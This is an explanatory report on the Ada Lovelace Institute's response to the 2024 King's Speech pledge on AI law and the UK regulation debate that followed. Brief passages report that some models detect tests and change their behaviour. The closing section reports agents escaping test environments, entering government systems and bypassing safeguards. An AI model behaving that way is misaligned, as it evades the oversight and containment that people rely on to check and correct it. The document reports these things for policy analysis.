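# The Ada Lovelace Institute's response to the July 2024 King's Speech on AI legislation

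## The July 2024 pledge and what the Institute said about it

On 17 July 2024 King Charles III read out the legislative plans of the UK's new Labour government, elected on 4 July. He devoted one sentence to artificial intelligence (AI), saying that ministers would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies how data and AI affect society, responded the same day. Its director, Gaia Marcus, welcomed the pledge, asked for a bill soon, and said that regulating the most advanced models was only the first step towards a wider body of law. By early December 2026 the government had still not introduced a dedicated AI bill.

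### What a King's Speech is

A parliament is the period between two general elections. It contains several sessions, and a King's Speech opens each one. The government writes the speech and the monarch reads it aloud, by custom in a neutral tone. According to *King's Speech*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for Government, a session usually lasts about a year, though the first after a general election tends to run longer. According to the Hansard Society's *What is the King's Speech?*, ministers use the speech to announce the major bills they plan for the session and to present their general policy aims.

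Naming a bill in the King's Speech is a firmer commitment than stating a general aim. Parliament can expect to see a named bill, or at least a draft, during that session, and officials publish notes on the day of the speech explaining what the bill will do and which parts of the UK it will cover. A general aim comes with no text, summary of contents or deadline. The government may still introduce bills that it left out of the speech, and Parliament handles them by the same procedure, but stating only a general aim leaves ministers much freer to delay or to change their minds about what the law should contain.

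### AI policy before the speech

The Conservative government that Labour replaced had chosen to leave AI to existing regulators. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out this policy in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The department listed five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions and obtain redress) and asked regulators to apply them within their own fields. The principles had no legal force, and the plan included no new AI regulator. Michelle Donelan, then the secretary of state, argued that legislating too early would risk placing undue burdens on businesses. The department expected to give regulators a legal duty later to have "due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the scheme worked without one.

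By February 2024 the Conservatives had moved some way towards binding rules. In its consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept to voluntary measures for the time being but made a case for future binding requirements on the few organisations that develop "highly capable general-purpose AI systems". The department wrote that it would legislate once it was confident that this was the right thing to do.

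Labour's election promise covered much the same companies but had no such waiting period. In *Kickstart economic growth*, its manifesto chapter on the economy, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The same sentence also promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people. The two parties therefore differed more about when to regulate than about which companies to regulate.

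Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said in February 2024 that a Labour government would bring in a statutory code, according to the lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Companies would have to share their test data with the government, tell it if they planned to build systems above a certain level of capability, and carry out safety tests under independent oversight.

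### The wording of the pledge

The official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), follows most of its legislative promises with the name of a bill. On workers' rights, the government "will legislate", and the name of the Employment Rights Bill follows. In the next sentence, on AI, the government "will seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to "place requirements on those ...", and no bill name follows. A few other promises also lack one, including a promise to restrict junk food advertising, but there ministers said that they would legislate.

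The Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?* counts 40 bills in the speech and its accompanying notes, the highest number since 2005. None is an AI bill. The notes, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), run to about a hundred pages and have an entry for each bill. In his introduction to them, the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, said of AI only that the government would harness its power "as we look to strengthen safety frameworks".

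Press reports before the speech had suggested that it would include an AI bill. The technology industry's trade body, techUK, had expected a narrow bill on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In *The first King's Speech of the new Government sets economic growth*, it called the bill's omission a "notable absence". Reuters, in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, reported that the government had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws", but Tech Monitor incorrectly reported that the government had announced a bill.

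Why the speech included no AI bill is a matter of guesswork. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *What did the UK King's Speech contain for business?* (2024), suggests that either the text was not ready or ministers wanted to consult further on the harder questions, and considers the first more likely. Davies, in *King's Speech* (2024), cited a *Financial Times* report that the technology department would launch a consultation but had set no timetable for it.

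The wording had also softened since the election. The manifesto promised to introduce "binding regulation", while the speech said the government would "seek to establish" legislation imposing "requirements". The IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* later compared the two texts and described the second as "somewhat more tentative". That seems fair, although any requirement that Parliament puts into law is binding, and both texts covered the same group of companies.

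### The Institute and its director

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018. The Institute's *Our funders* lists eight founding partners: three learned societies (the British Academy, the Royal Society and the Royal Statistical Society), Luminate, techUK, the Wellcome Trust, the Alan Turing Institute and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. The Foundation also funds the Institute, which has received additional money from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation. The Institute says these arrangements support its independence from government, universities and the private sector. techUK represents technology companies, but it is not on the list of funders.

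The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) announced Marcus's appointment in April, and she started in June, weeks before the speech. She had spent much of her earlier career in government, where she headed the National Data Strategy at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and later held senior data posts at the Office for National Statistics and the department responsible for housing and local government. She had also worked on data for the charities Parkinson's UK and Centrepoint.

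### Marcus's statement of 17 July 2024

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) published Marcus's response as a short statement. She began by welcoming what she took as confirmation that ministers would seek to legislate "in this Parliament" and so keep their manifesto promise of binding regulation. This went slightly further than the King's Speech, which gave no date for the AI legislation. The word "binding" came from the manifesto. Marcus combined the two documents and so held ministers to the firmer version of their promise.

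She then urged ministers to act quickly. She said the government would need to "maintain momentum" and bring forward a bill "as soon as is practicable", and further on she repeated that the Institute hoped to see one "early in this Parliament". Without the word "early", ministers could have waited until 2029, because a parliament can last five years. She argued that AI systems were already entering public services and the economy, with risks as well as benefits, and that the public, businesses and investors all had something to gain from clear rules.

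Marcus said that voluntary commitments, the promises AI companies make without any law to enforce them, were "not good enough". She said that only "hard rules enshrined in law" could give companies a reason to comply and regulators the power to act, and that the Institute had long argued this. Five months earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) had used almost the same words in its reply to the Conservative government's consultation response. Michael Birtwistle, its associate director for law and policy, warned then that without legislation the UK would depend on the goodwill of companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta. He called the government's approach "all eyes, no hands", meaning that ministers had equipped themselves to watch for risks but not to prevent them.

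Both statements apply the point to "developers and deployers" of AI. Developers build the models, and deployers are the employers, public bodies and businesses that use AI systems. The July pledge covered only developers of frontier models.

The most important passage addresses that gap. Regulating the most advanced foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build many different products) was "an urgent task", Marcus said, "but it is only the first step" towards the comprehensive framework that the UK would need. She asked for this step to be taken early and did not oppose a narrow bill with duties only for the few companies at the frontier. Nor did she ask ministers to delay such a bill until they had something broader, or make the Institute's support depend on a wider scope. But she warned that even a well-drafted law of this kind would leave most of the work towards a comprehensive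 framework undone.

She did not say how the rest should follow. The phrase "first step" suggests a frontier law now and other laws later, but her statement does not rule out a single large bill. She also did not propose a capability threshold for the first law, a penalty for breaking it or a body to enforce it. The government had not published a draft, and at this stage the Institute was arguing about what the law should cover.

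Marcus said comprehensive legislation would need to cover "sensitive or high-risk" applications, and she gave three examples: live facial recognition by the police, AI in the public sector, and AI in the workplace. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist while they are still in view. In all three examples, the risk depends heavily on who uses a system and on whom, so duties on a handful of model developers would address it indirectly at best. Birtwistle had raised two of these areas in the February statement. He pointed out that no dedicated regulator covered the workplace or central government functions such as tax and benefits, and said nobody would be accountable for applying the Conservatives' principles there.

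Marcus next said that regulators would need "new powers, resources and statutory underpinning", as would the bodies that support them, including the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and the government's central work on assessing AI risks. AISI tests frontier models. The Sunak government set it up in 2023, and it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Statutory underpinning would mean that an Act of Parliament established it and set out its duties and powers. Without such an Act, ministers can reshape or close it by their own decision, and it has no legal right to demand access to a model. Marcus did not say in July how much funding was needed, but in February Birtwistle had compared the £10 million that the government was offering regulators with the hundreds of millions of pounds that the country spends each year on safety in other critical industries.

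Marcus also asked for new channels of transparency and redress, so that people could see what AI was doing in their lives and ultimately "have a say in when and how this happens". Having a say would give the public some influence over whether an organisation uses AI at all, as well as a right to complain after something has gone wrong, but Marcus did not describe a mechanism.

At the end of the statement, Marcus said AI regulation was not "being created in a vacuum", because the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, and the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination, already gave people important protections. She was therefore interested in the Digital Information and Smart Data Bill, which did appear on the government's list. She was pleased that it put data-sharing for public benefit ahead of "previous efforts to change fundamental protections for personal data", a reference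 to a Conservative bill that had fallen when the election was called.

Marcus's reservation was about the new bill's research provisions, and she wanted safeguards to stop companies from abusing them. Osborne Clarke explained that the provisions would let scientists use data on the basis of "broad consent" and would apply equally to those working in commercial settings.

### The response to the November 2023 speech

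Eight months earlier, the Institute had responded to a King's Speech that contained no AI legislation. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government presented that speech on 7 November 2023, days after hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. WiredGov's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023) records that the House of Commons science committee had asked that summer for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the new session.

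Birtwistle spoke for the Institute on that occasion, and the fullest report of his remarks is Research Live's *UK risking being 'left behind' on AI regulation without new laws* (2023). He said the UK risked falling behind the United States and the European Union, and that "there can be no substitute for legislation" to protect the public, empower regulators and give people routes to redress. He objected that the white paper's five principles had no statutory footing, so regulators had no legal obligation to consider them.

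Marcus's statement returns to protection, regulators' powers and redress, which the Institute had already raised before the change of government. In November 2023, though, Birtwistle still had to make the case for legislating at all. By July 2024 ministers had accepted the case for legislating on frontier developers, so Marcus could spend most of her statement on how much further the law should go.

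The treatment of existing law also changed. Birtwistle had said that data protection and equality law were "not enough" on their own and that the government was weakening some of the safeguards. He was particularly concerned about the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which ministers had carried over from the previous session and which he described as the only remaining bill through which AI regulation could be influenced. In February he criticised it for making it easier to automate decisions about people without proper human oversight. The bill fell before the election, which accounts for some of the warmth in Marcus's closing remarks.

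## The Institute's case for regulating more than the most powerful models

Marcus's July 2024 statement was too short to explain why a law on frontier developers would not be enough. The Institute had already published most of its reasons in a 2023 report on UK regulation and in research on how companies and governments test AI models. It later added to its case with opinion polls and oral evidence to Parliament.

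### A hiring tool that a narrow bill would miss

Suppose a retailer receives thousands of job applications and buys software to rank them. The software company trained a small model on records of the people its customers had hired. If those customers favoured men, the model may learn to give lower scores to CVs that look like women's. The model cost little to train and can only rank CVs, so it is far from being a frontier model.

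No frontier developer was involved in this tool, so a narrow bill would not cover it. Comprehensive legislation would cover the software company and the retailer. The government has never published a draft of such a law, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) recommends measures it could include.

| Party | Narrow bill | Comprehensive legislation on the Institute's lines |
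|---|---|---|
| Software company | No new duty | Meet safety requirements before sale, give regulators information, and bear liability for the risks it is best placed to reduce |
| Retailer | No new duty | Assess the tool's effects and give applicants meaningful information about decisions |
| Regulator | No new power over the tool | Clear responsibility for recruitment, with power to inspect the software and its data |
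| Rejected applicant | No new right | Stronger rights to an explanation, and an ombudsman to take up complaints |

Birtwistle told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 29 October 2025 that every business could get off-the-shelf tools to scan CVs, and that these often ran on a large language model. He also cited Amazon's withdrawal of its own recruitment tool as an example of the risk of discrimination (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025).

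If the retailer's tool ran on a frontier model, a narrow bill would bind that model's developer but might still do little for the applicant. The software company and the retailer would decide what the model looks for, what score an applicant needs and whether a person checks the result. Testing the model for its ability to assist cyberattacks would not cover those choices.

### Gaps between the regulators

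The Institute wrote its 2023 report in response to the Conservative white paper. Much of its argument also applies to a narrow bill, because both plans leave existing regulators to oversee how AI is used. The Institute judged the white paper by three tests: whether safeguards extend across the whole economy (coverage), whether regulators and others have the powers and money to apply them (capability), and whether rules will arrive before risky practices become hard to undo (urgency).

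The Institute found that finance and pharmaceuticals had strong regulators that could build AI into their existing work. It found no clear regulator for recruitment or much of retail, and an uneven patchwork of regulation in education and policing. It also found gaps in coverage of the workplace, tax and benefits, which Birtwistle raised again in February 2024.

The Institute commissioned the law firm AWO to find out how much protection people would have in practice. AWO's lawyers rated the protection in three cases: an AI system that manages shifts in a workplace, another that analyses biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the face or voice) for a mortgage application, and a Department for Work and Pensions chatbot that advises benefits applicants.

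| Question | Workplace shifts | Mortgage check | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law set requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Could the person enforce it in practice? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

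The mortgage applicant does best overall because finance has a dedicated regulator with strong enforcement powers and a free ombudsman. But the applicant would still struggle to discover that anything had gone wrong, because the system's reasoning is opaque. The shift worker would have to bring a civil claim or go to an employment tribunal, and neither would help if the software had only made working conditions worse.

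The Institute paid for these judgements, which lawyers made about three invented cases. AWO also assumed that Parliament would pass the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which later fell. But the comparison between sectors does not depend much on that bill, and it supports the Institute's main claim that people's protection depends on which regulator they have.

The Institute made 18 recommendations. It asked ministers to review people's rights under data protection and equality law and to legislate where those rights fell short. It also asked them to explore creating an AI ombudsman and to say who would apply the white paper's principles where no regulator had the job. It argued that regulators needed much more money, and that ministers should consider giving them a common set of powers that would let them act against developers before a product went on sale. It also argued that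 regulators should have a legal duty to consider the principles and report to Parliament on progress, because a regulator could satisfy a duty only to "have regard" to the principles by mentioning them in a strategy.

A year before the King's Speech, the Institute was already asking for rules on model developers as well as rules on use. Its recommendations included setting aside parliamentary time for a law on foundation models and requiring their developers to report to government. It expected the white paper's scheme to take at least a year to start, by which time businesses would have built the new models into everyday products.

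### The objection that existing law is enough

One objection is that the Equality Act already covers the retailer's discrimination, and that the UK GDPR restricts significant decisions a computer makes alone. The Institute accepts that these laws matter, as Marcus said in July 2024.

Its reply is mostly about enforcement. Outside sectors such as finance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) are responsible for enforcement. AWO concluded that the two bodies "do not have sufficient powers, resources, or sources of information" to protect people reliably. People then have to go to court, which is slow and expensive. The woman whom the hiring tool marked down would see only a rejection email, and without other applicants' scores she could not tell that she had a case.

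Birtwistle repeated the argument in his 2025 evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. He said that the routes for people to exercise their data and human rights would not work for most people in most cases, and that the EHRC itself had said its funding limited its response to AI. He added that the Data (Use and Access) Act had widened the conditions under which organisations may automate decisions about people. The Act grew out of the data bill that Marcus had partly welcomed in July 2024.

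Some of these problems need funding more than new law. A better-funded ICO could enforce existing rules more often, and the Institute has asked for that too. But funding would not give the EHRC the powers it lacks, create a regulator for recruitment, or help the shift worker whose conditions have worsened without anyone breaking the law.

### Responsibility along the supply chain

One company may train a model, another may adapt it for a particular purpose, and a third may buy the finished product. At the October 2025 hearing, Baroness Kennedy, a member of the committee, asked who should be responsible when such a product causes harm. She was unconvinced by claims that the number of layers made it impossible to say, because the owners of a car company can be responsible for its engines without understanding them.

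Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster who gave evidence beside Birtwistle, said AI can make it harder to assign responsibility in medicine. ECG machines have long suggested diagnoses, and doctors remain responsible because they are trained in how the machines work and where they fail. With some AI systems, nobody can explain explicitly to the doctor how the software reached its answer, and Fong was uncertain how to apportion responsibility in those cases.

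Birtwistle told the committee that a tendency to discriminate in a large language model will spread into every product that other companies build on it. The organisations using those products cannot audit the model and may lack the technical knowledge to try. He therefore wanted obligations on companies further up the supply chain, and liability rules that reward them for managing risks after a product is on sale. He said that most regulators, unlike the medicines and medical devices regulator, cannot look further up the supply chain.

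In 2023, the Institute gave an economic reason for regulating more than the most powerful models. Large developers can use contracts to pass legal and financial risk to smaller companies at the end of the supply chain. Britain is stronger in building and installing AI products than in training the underlying models, so British businesses would tend to carry the risk.

Only frontier developers can correct a fault in the underlying model, which supports a law on them, but the Institute wanted regulation to go further. Birtwistle said he expected the government's bill to deal with what the government called "tomorrow's models, not today's", and so to provide no meaningful way to manage the effects of systems such as ChatGPT. Duties on the developer would also leave the retailer without guidance on what to check before relying on a hiring tool. Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton,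 suggested at the same hearing that buyers could set conditions and refuse to buy from developers who did not meet them. That could work for a large public body, but a small firm has little bargaining power over a company the size of Google.

### What tests of a model can establish

A narrow bill would probably rely on testing models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) examined how much such tests can show. Between January and April 2024, the Institute's researchers interviewed 16 experts from model developers, testing companies, universities and civil society groups, and reviewed the published research. A government research programme supported the project, according to the Institute's *Evaluation of foundation models*.

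Testers mostly used two methods. In benchmarking, they give a model a standard set of questions and compare its score with those of other models. In red teaming, people attack the model to find its weaknesses. The Institute found both useful for exploring what a model can do, but not enough to determine whether the model, or anything built on it, is safe. Developers can make a model look better by training it on the benchmark questions or choosing tests it does well on. Red teaming is expensive, and its results are hard to compare.

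Interviewees also said that poor results did not always change a company's decision to release a model.

The Institute had previewed these findings in May 2024, shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul. The Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) added two problems that better test questions would not solve. First, a small change to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably and remove safety features, so testing one version may reveal little about the next. Second, safety depends on the setting. Regulators who assess a new drug know roughly who will take it and for what, but a foundation model may be used in settings as different as a search engine and a benefits office.

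The government's own tests at the time illustrate the difference between assessing a model and assessing how it is used. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* lists the areas its tests covered in April 2024: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, the strength of safeguards, and autonomous action. A model could do well in all four areas and still rank job applicants unfairly.

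In the same post, the Institute criticised the voluntary arrangements for testing. According to press reports, three of the four main developers had not given the government early access to their latest models. Testers who did get access could usually put questions to the model but not examine its training data. The Institute wanted the law to provide powers to demand access and block unsafe releases, arguing that testing meant little without a power to refuse approval.

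That demand is hard to reconcile with the full study. The Institute ranked exploring risks first among the uses regulators could make of current tests, investigating a particular company second, and deciding whether a product may go on sale last. Parliament could give a regulator the power to block a model before anyone had a dependable test for making that decision. The Institute proposed investing in the science and developing tests for particular uses, and was confident that this would overcome many of the problems.

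The AI Security Institute now describes testing leading systems before their public release as part of its work, so access appears to have improved since then, though it still depends on companies' consent. Its tests have also moved closer to ordinary use. In June 2026 it published a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI, using questions based on how real users ask, in speech and text and in five languages.

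The Institute's 2024 argument still holds, and a new difficulty with testing models adds a reason it did not give at the time. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific review, reports that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* adds that tests before release do not always predict what systems do afterwards.

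Checks on finished products also have weaknesses. A May 2026 report by the Institute found limited evidence that current methods of checking AI in the public sector work, and warned that many rely on organisations assessing themselves, according to Think Digital Partners' summary, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

### What the public wants

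The Institute also argues that the public expects binding rules. Its best evidence is two surveys it ran with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The two institutes' *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports the first, of over 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 report of the same title covers the second, of 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. The second sample came from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random, and 62% of the members invited took part.

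The researchers asked people what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with AI, and let them choose several answers. The most common answer was laws and regulation, chosen by 72%, up from 62% in the earlier survey, followed by procedures for appealing against AI decisions at 65%. In a separate question, 88% said it was important that the government or regulators, not just private companies, had the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

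People's views also varied with how AI was used, which fits the Institute's argument about context. Some 91% of respondents saw police facial recognition as beneficial, while 39% were concerned about it, rising to 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents. Only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, so few people would know to complain about it.

The second set of figures comes from a poll of 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reported the results for the Institute. The figure of 89% appears there three times, for different questions:

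- 89% agreed that AI products should stay off the market "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down".
- 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently.
- 89% supported a power for government or regulators to halt the use and distribution of AI tools found to cause harm.

Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI if that meant lighter rules, and 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs before the public's.

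The surveys leave little doubt that most people favour regulation in general, but some claims based on them are overstated. Parker wrote that the public had "never wanted regulation more". The Institute, in describing its methods, calls the rise from 62% to 72% indicative of a trend, not conclusive, because the two samples differed and the earlier one left out Northern Ireland. In the uncorrected transcript of the October hearing, Fong wrongly attributes the 72% to a separate Oxford study.

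The polls are weaker evidence of what people would give up for regulation. Respondents could choose "laws and regulation" from a list of things that would be reassuring without having to accept any drawback. The 2025 poll did mention a drawback, but "slows things down" could mean a month's delay to a shopping assistant or years without a better cancer scan. It also asked about proof of safety, which the Institute's own study had found current tests cannot provide.

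The result is closer when the question is worded differently. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), published by the technology policy think tank ITIF two days before the King's Speech, reports that 39% preferred to prioritise UK technological leadership and 43% responsible development. The 39% is almost the same as Parker's 38%, but in this poll less than half the public chose the alternative. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* asked 2,774 adults to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six policies. More chose safety on all six, though opinion was almost evenly split on digital identity and access to health service data.

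These questions also don't measure how much people care about AI compared with other issues. When the Office for National Statistics (2025) asked adults in Great Britain in August 2025 about the important issues facing the country, the most common answers were the cost of living (87%), the health service (82%) and the economy (70%). None of the main results from the Institute's polls comes from a question that asked people to choose between a law covering only a few frontier developers and one that also covers employers, police forces and public services.

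## The cases for a narrow bill, for no new law and for a rights-based law

Politicians, companies and campaigners have argued since 2024 over what kind of AI law to pass, if any, a choice those polls did not cover. Some want a short first law on frontier developers, while others prefer to keep relying on existing regulators. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had heard evidence from Birtwistle, asked for a much broader law than the government had promised.

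### A narrow first bill

Kyle argued for a narrow bill on the grounds that companies had already agreed to most of what it would contain. At London Tech Week in June 2024, he repeated that Labour would require frontier developers to release their safety data. *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*, by the law firm Harbottle & Lewis, reported that he wanted to "legislate the standards that are already in the voluntary code".

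A narrow bill would bind companies to their promises, which would require little of those that already kept them. Parliament could pass it without first deciding what to do about hiring software or police cameras. Harbottle & Lewis also suggested that standards for the most powerful models might "wash through all industries", because so many products depend on those models.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* makes the fullest argument for starting with a narrow bill. The former prime minister's think tank published the paper in September 2024 with academics from Oxford and Cambridge. Contributors included a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and policy directors at Microsoft and Meta, and all three companies had a direct interest in the bill. According to an editor's note, contributors did not necessarily endorse every point.

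Press reports at the time said the bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into a public body at arm's length from ministers. The joint paper broadly supported both aims. It argued that sector regulators were best placed to judge how AI affected their own fields, though they needed more money, expertise and powers. But the government had no means of assessing a general-purpose model that might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A frontier bill could fill that gap without competing with the existing regulators, so "not everything has to go into this first bill".

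The case for a narrow bill rested on uncertainty about later models. Its proponents described the national security risks from the models of 2024 as limited. They argued that companies were spending billions of dollars on systems whose abilities nobody could predict, and that the government needed to learn how to assess them in advance. They wanted duties only for well-resourced developers, because those companies could bear the cost and the state could not supervise everyone who builds AI.

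They also wanted to leave technical details out of the Act. A law on "the most powerful models" has to define them, and one common method is to count the calculations used in training. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a US executive order then in force used 10^26. A Californian bill set a training cost threshold of $100 million. They preferred to let expert bodies combine several measures and update them, because training gets cheaper and someone could build a small model for a harmful purpose.

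They made their support conditional on ministers giving existing regulators much more money and publishing a timetable for dealing with other AI risks in the same parliament. The government had allocated £400 million to AISI up to the end of the decade, compared with £10 million for the regulators. Marcus had set no such conditions in July. They also warned ministers not to rush, but the date they suggested, early 2025, would have met Marcus's request for a bill early in the parliament.

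The paper is less convincing on enforcement. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their models and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The paper accepts that some of these promises would be hard to turn into law. A company with a legal duty to set a threshold could still choose a lax one.

They did not want AISI to become a regulator, because they thought companies would trust it less. They suggested that ministers might impose penalties in the meantime, but doubted that fines would change much or that Britain could stop a worldwide release alone. At one point they cited the absence of similar US rules as a reason to regulate the use of AI but not models for now, which is hard to reconcile with their case for a frontier bill.

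OpenUK, which promotes open-source technology, liked the narrow scope for a different reason. *Computing reports 'King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'* (Lwin, 2024) quotes OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, welcoming a focus that was "appropriately narrow and from a safety lens". She wanted to avoid limiting British innovation or closing off markets, and she thought openness was essential to building successful AI companies. A law covering only the largest models would spare most small open-source developers.

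### Caution about any new law

Nathan Benaich, the founding partner of Air Street Capital, opposed moving quickly even on frontier models. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in how heavily Britain regulates them. He said AI labs would be "breathing a sigh of relief" that the government had not rushed ahead. He called the existing sector-based approach "a crucial competitive advantage versus the EU" and said ministers should change it only "with the utmost caution", NDTV reported.

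One argument for this position is that a financial regulator already understands lending and can change its guidance on AI faster than Parliament can amend an Act. The Tony Blair Institute paper praises the same approach as adaptable and grounded in context. But Benaich's quoted remarks do not address sectors without a strong regulator, such as recruitment.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the pledge on frontier models "troubling". Bhatti and Lisinska, in *King's Speech Outlines Strong Growth, Data, and Cyber Plans*, argued that no country had yet legislated for safe AI without losing a "pro-innovation outlook". They said that frontier companies brought investment and expertise, and that restrictive legislation might discourage investment in AI and its use. They wanted Britain to move away from the EU's approach to technology regulation.

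Their argument about other countries was difficult to test in July 2024, because the EU's AI Act did not enter into force until the following month and its effect on companies was not yet known. They did welcome the data bill, which they expected to make compliance easier, but they worried that it would give more powers to regulators who might not be well placed to use them.

### The Joint Committee's rights-based law

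The Joint Committee on Human Rights has 12 members, six from each House of Parliament, including Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat politicians. It began its inquiry in July 2025, received over 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. On 14 September 2026 it published its conclusion that existing law does not protect people adequately. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said that no country's approach to AI was "fit for purpose". Bhatti and Lisinska had said something similar two years earlier, but took it as a reason for restraint.

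Like the Institute, the committee objected that large developers could pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. It wanted whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. Everyone who designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system would have to take care to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. The duties would depend on each organisation's role and the seriousness of the risk. Systems for shopping or planning social events would face lighter rules, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

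High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and the bill would ban some uses. The committee suggested banning subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data, with a public consultation to settle the list. Rijo reports that the committee also wanted to ban the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade human control. This would restrict frontier developers far more than Kyle's plan. Sobel had separately proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers supported it.

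Much of this resembles what the Institute wants. In July 2026 the Institute also called for a dedicated regulator for AI developers, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). That brought it closer to the committee's position, but their proposals still differ.

| Question | Ada Lovelace Institute | Joint Committee on Human Rights |
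|---|---|---|
| Who would have duties? | Model developers and companies further along the supply chain | Everyone who designs, develops or deploys high-risk systems |
| Who would enforce them? | Existing regulators with more money and powers (2023); a dedicated regulator for AI developers (2026) | One independent AI regulator, able to set codes of practice and impose sanctions |
| What would happen before release? | The regulator could demand access for testing and set conditions | High-risk systems would need approval |
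| Would the law ban anything? | The July 2024 statement proposed no bans | Yes, some uses and some very powerful systems |
| One law or several? | A law on frontier models could come first | One wide-ranging AI Bill |

Birtwistle had helped inform the inquiry, so the similarities are not independent support for the Institute's views. But the committee has gone further than Marcus did in 2024. For example, she wanted the law to cover police facial recognition but did not ask Parliament to ban it.

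Prior approval and the ban on uncontrollable systems would depend on tests that can identify a dangerous system, but the Institute's own research found that current tests were a poor basis for such decisions. Funding would also be a difficulty. Regulators warned the committee at a hearing in February 2026 that legal powers would not be enough by themselves, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 regulators already have responsibilities relating to AI. A single regulator would give people one place to take their concerns but would need expertise in fields as different as policing and lending.

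The government had two months to reply. On 1 December 2026 the digital rights charity Open Rights Group published a letter, dated 17 November, from ten campaigners and experts to the prime minister. The *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) says the reply was due by 14 November and had not arrived. There was still no news of a reply in early December.

The signatories asked for a bill with duties across the life of an AI system, bans on technologies incompatible with human rights, and an independent regulator. They also wanted the UK to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, which it has signed, and to allow no exemptions that would weaken people's rights. Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and JUSTICE were among the organisations represented, but the Ada Lovelace Institute was not. One signatory, Professor Gina Neff, had also contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's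 paper, which proposed a narrow bill.

### Whether the risk lies in the model or its use

In 2024 supporters of a frontier law had to argue mostly from what future models might do, but by late 2026 they could point to actual incidents. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

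These incidents support regulating developers. If an agent escapes while its developer is still testing it, rules for employers, police forces and other users of AI come too late to prevent the escape. The Tony Blair Institute described the risks as limited in 2024, and the incidents make that description look out of date.

But a law that only required companies to test models and share the results might not prevent such an escape either, because it happens during the test. The law would also need to require developers to contain models during testing and to report failures. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of both requirements among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards for frontier AI. The others include the lack of a legal right to examine models and the lack of a power to stop dangerous activity.

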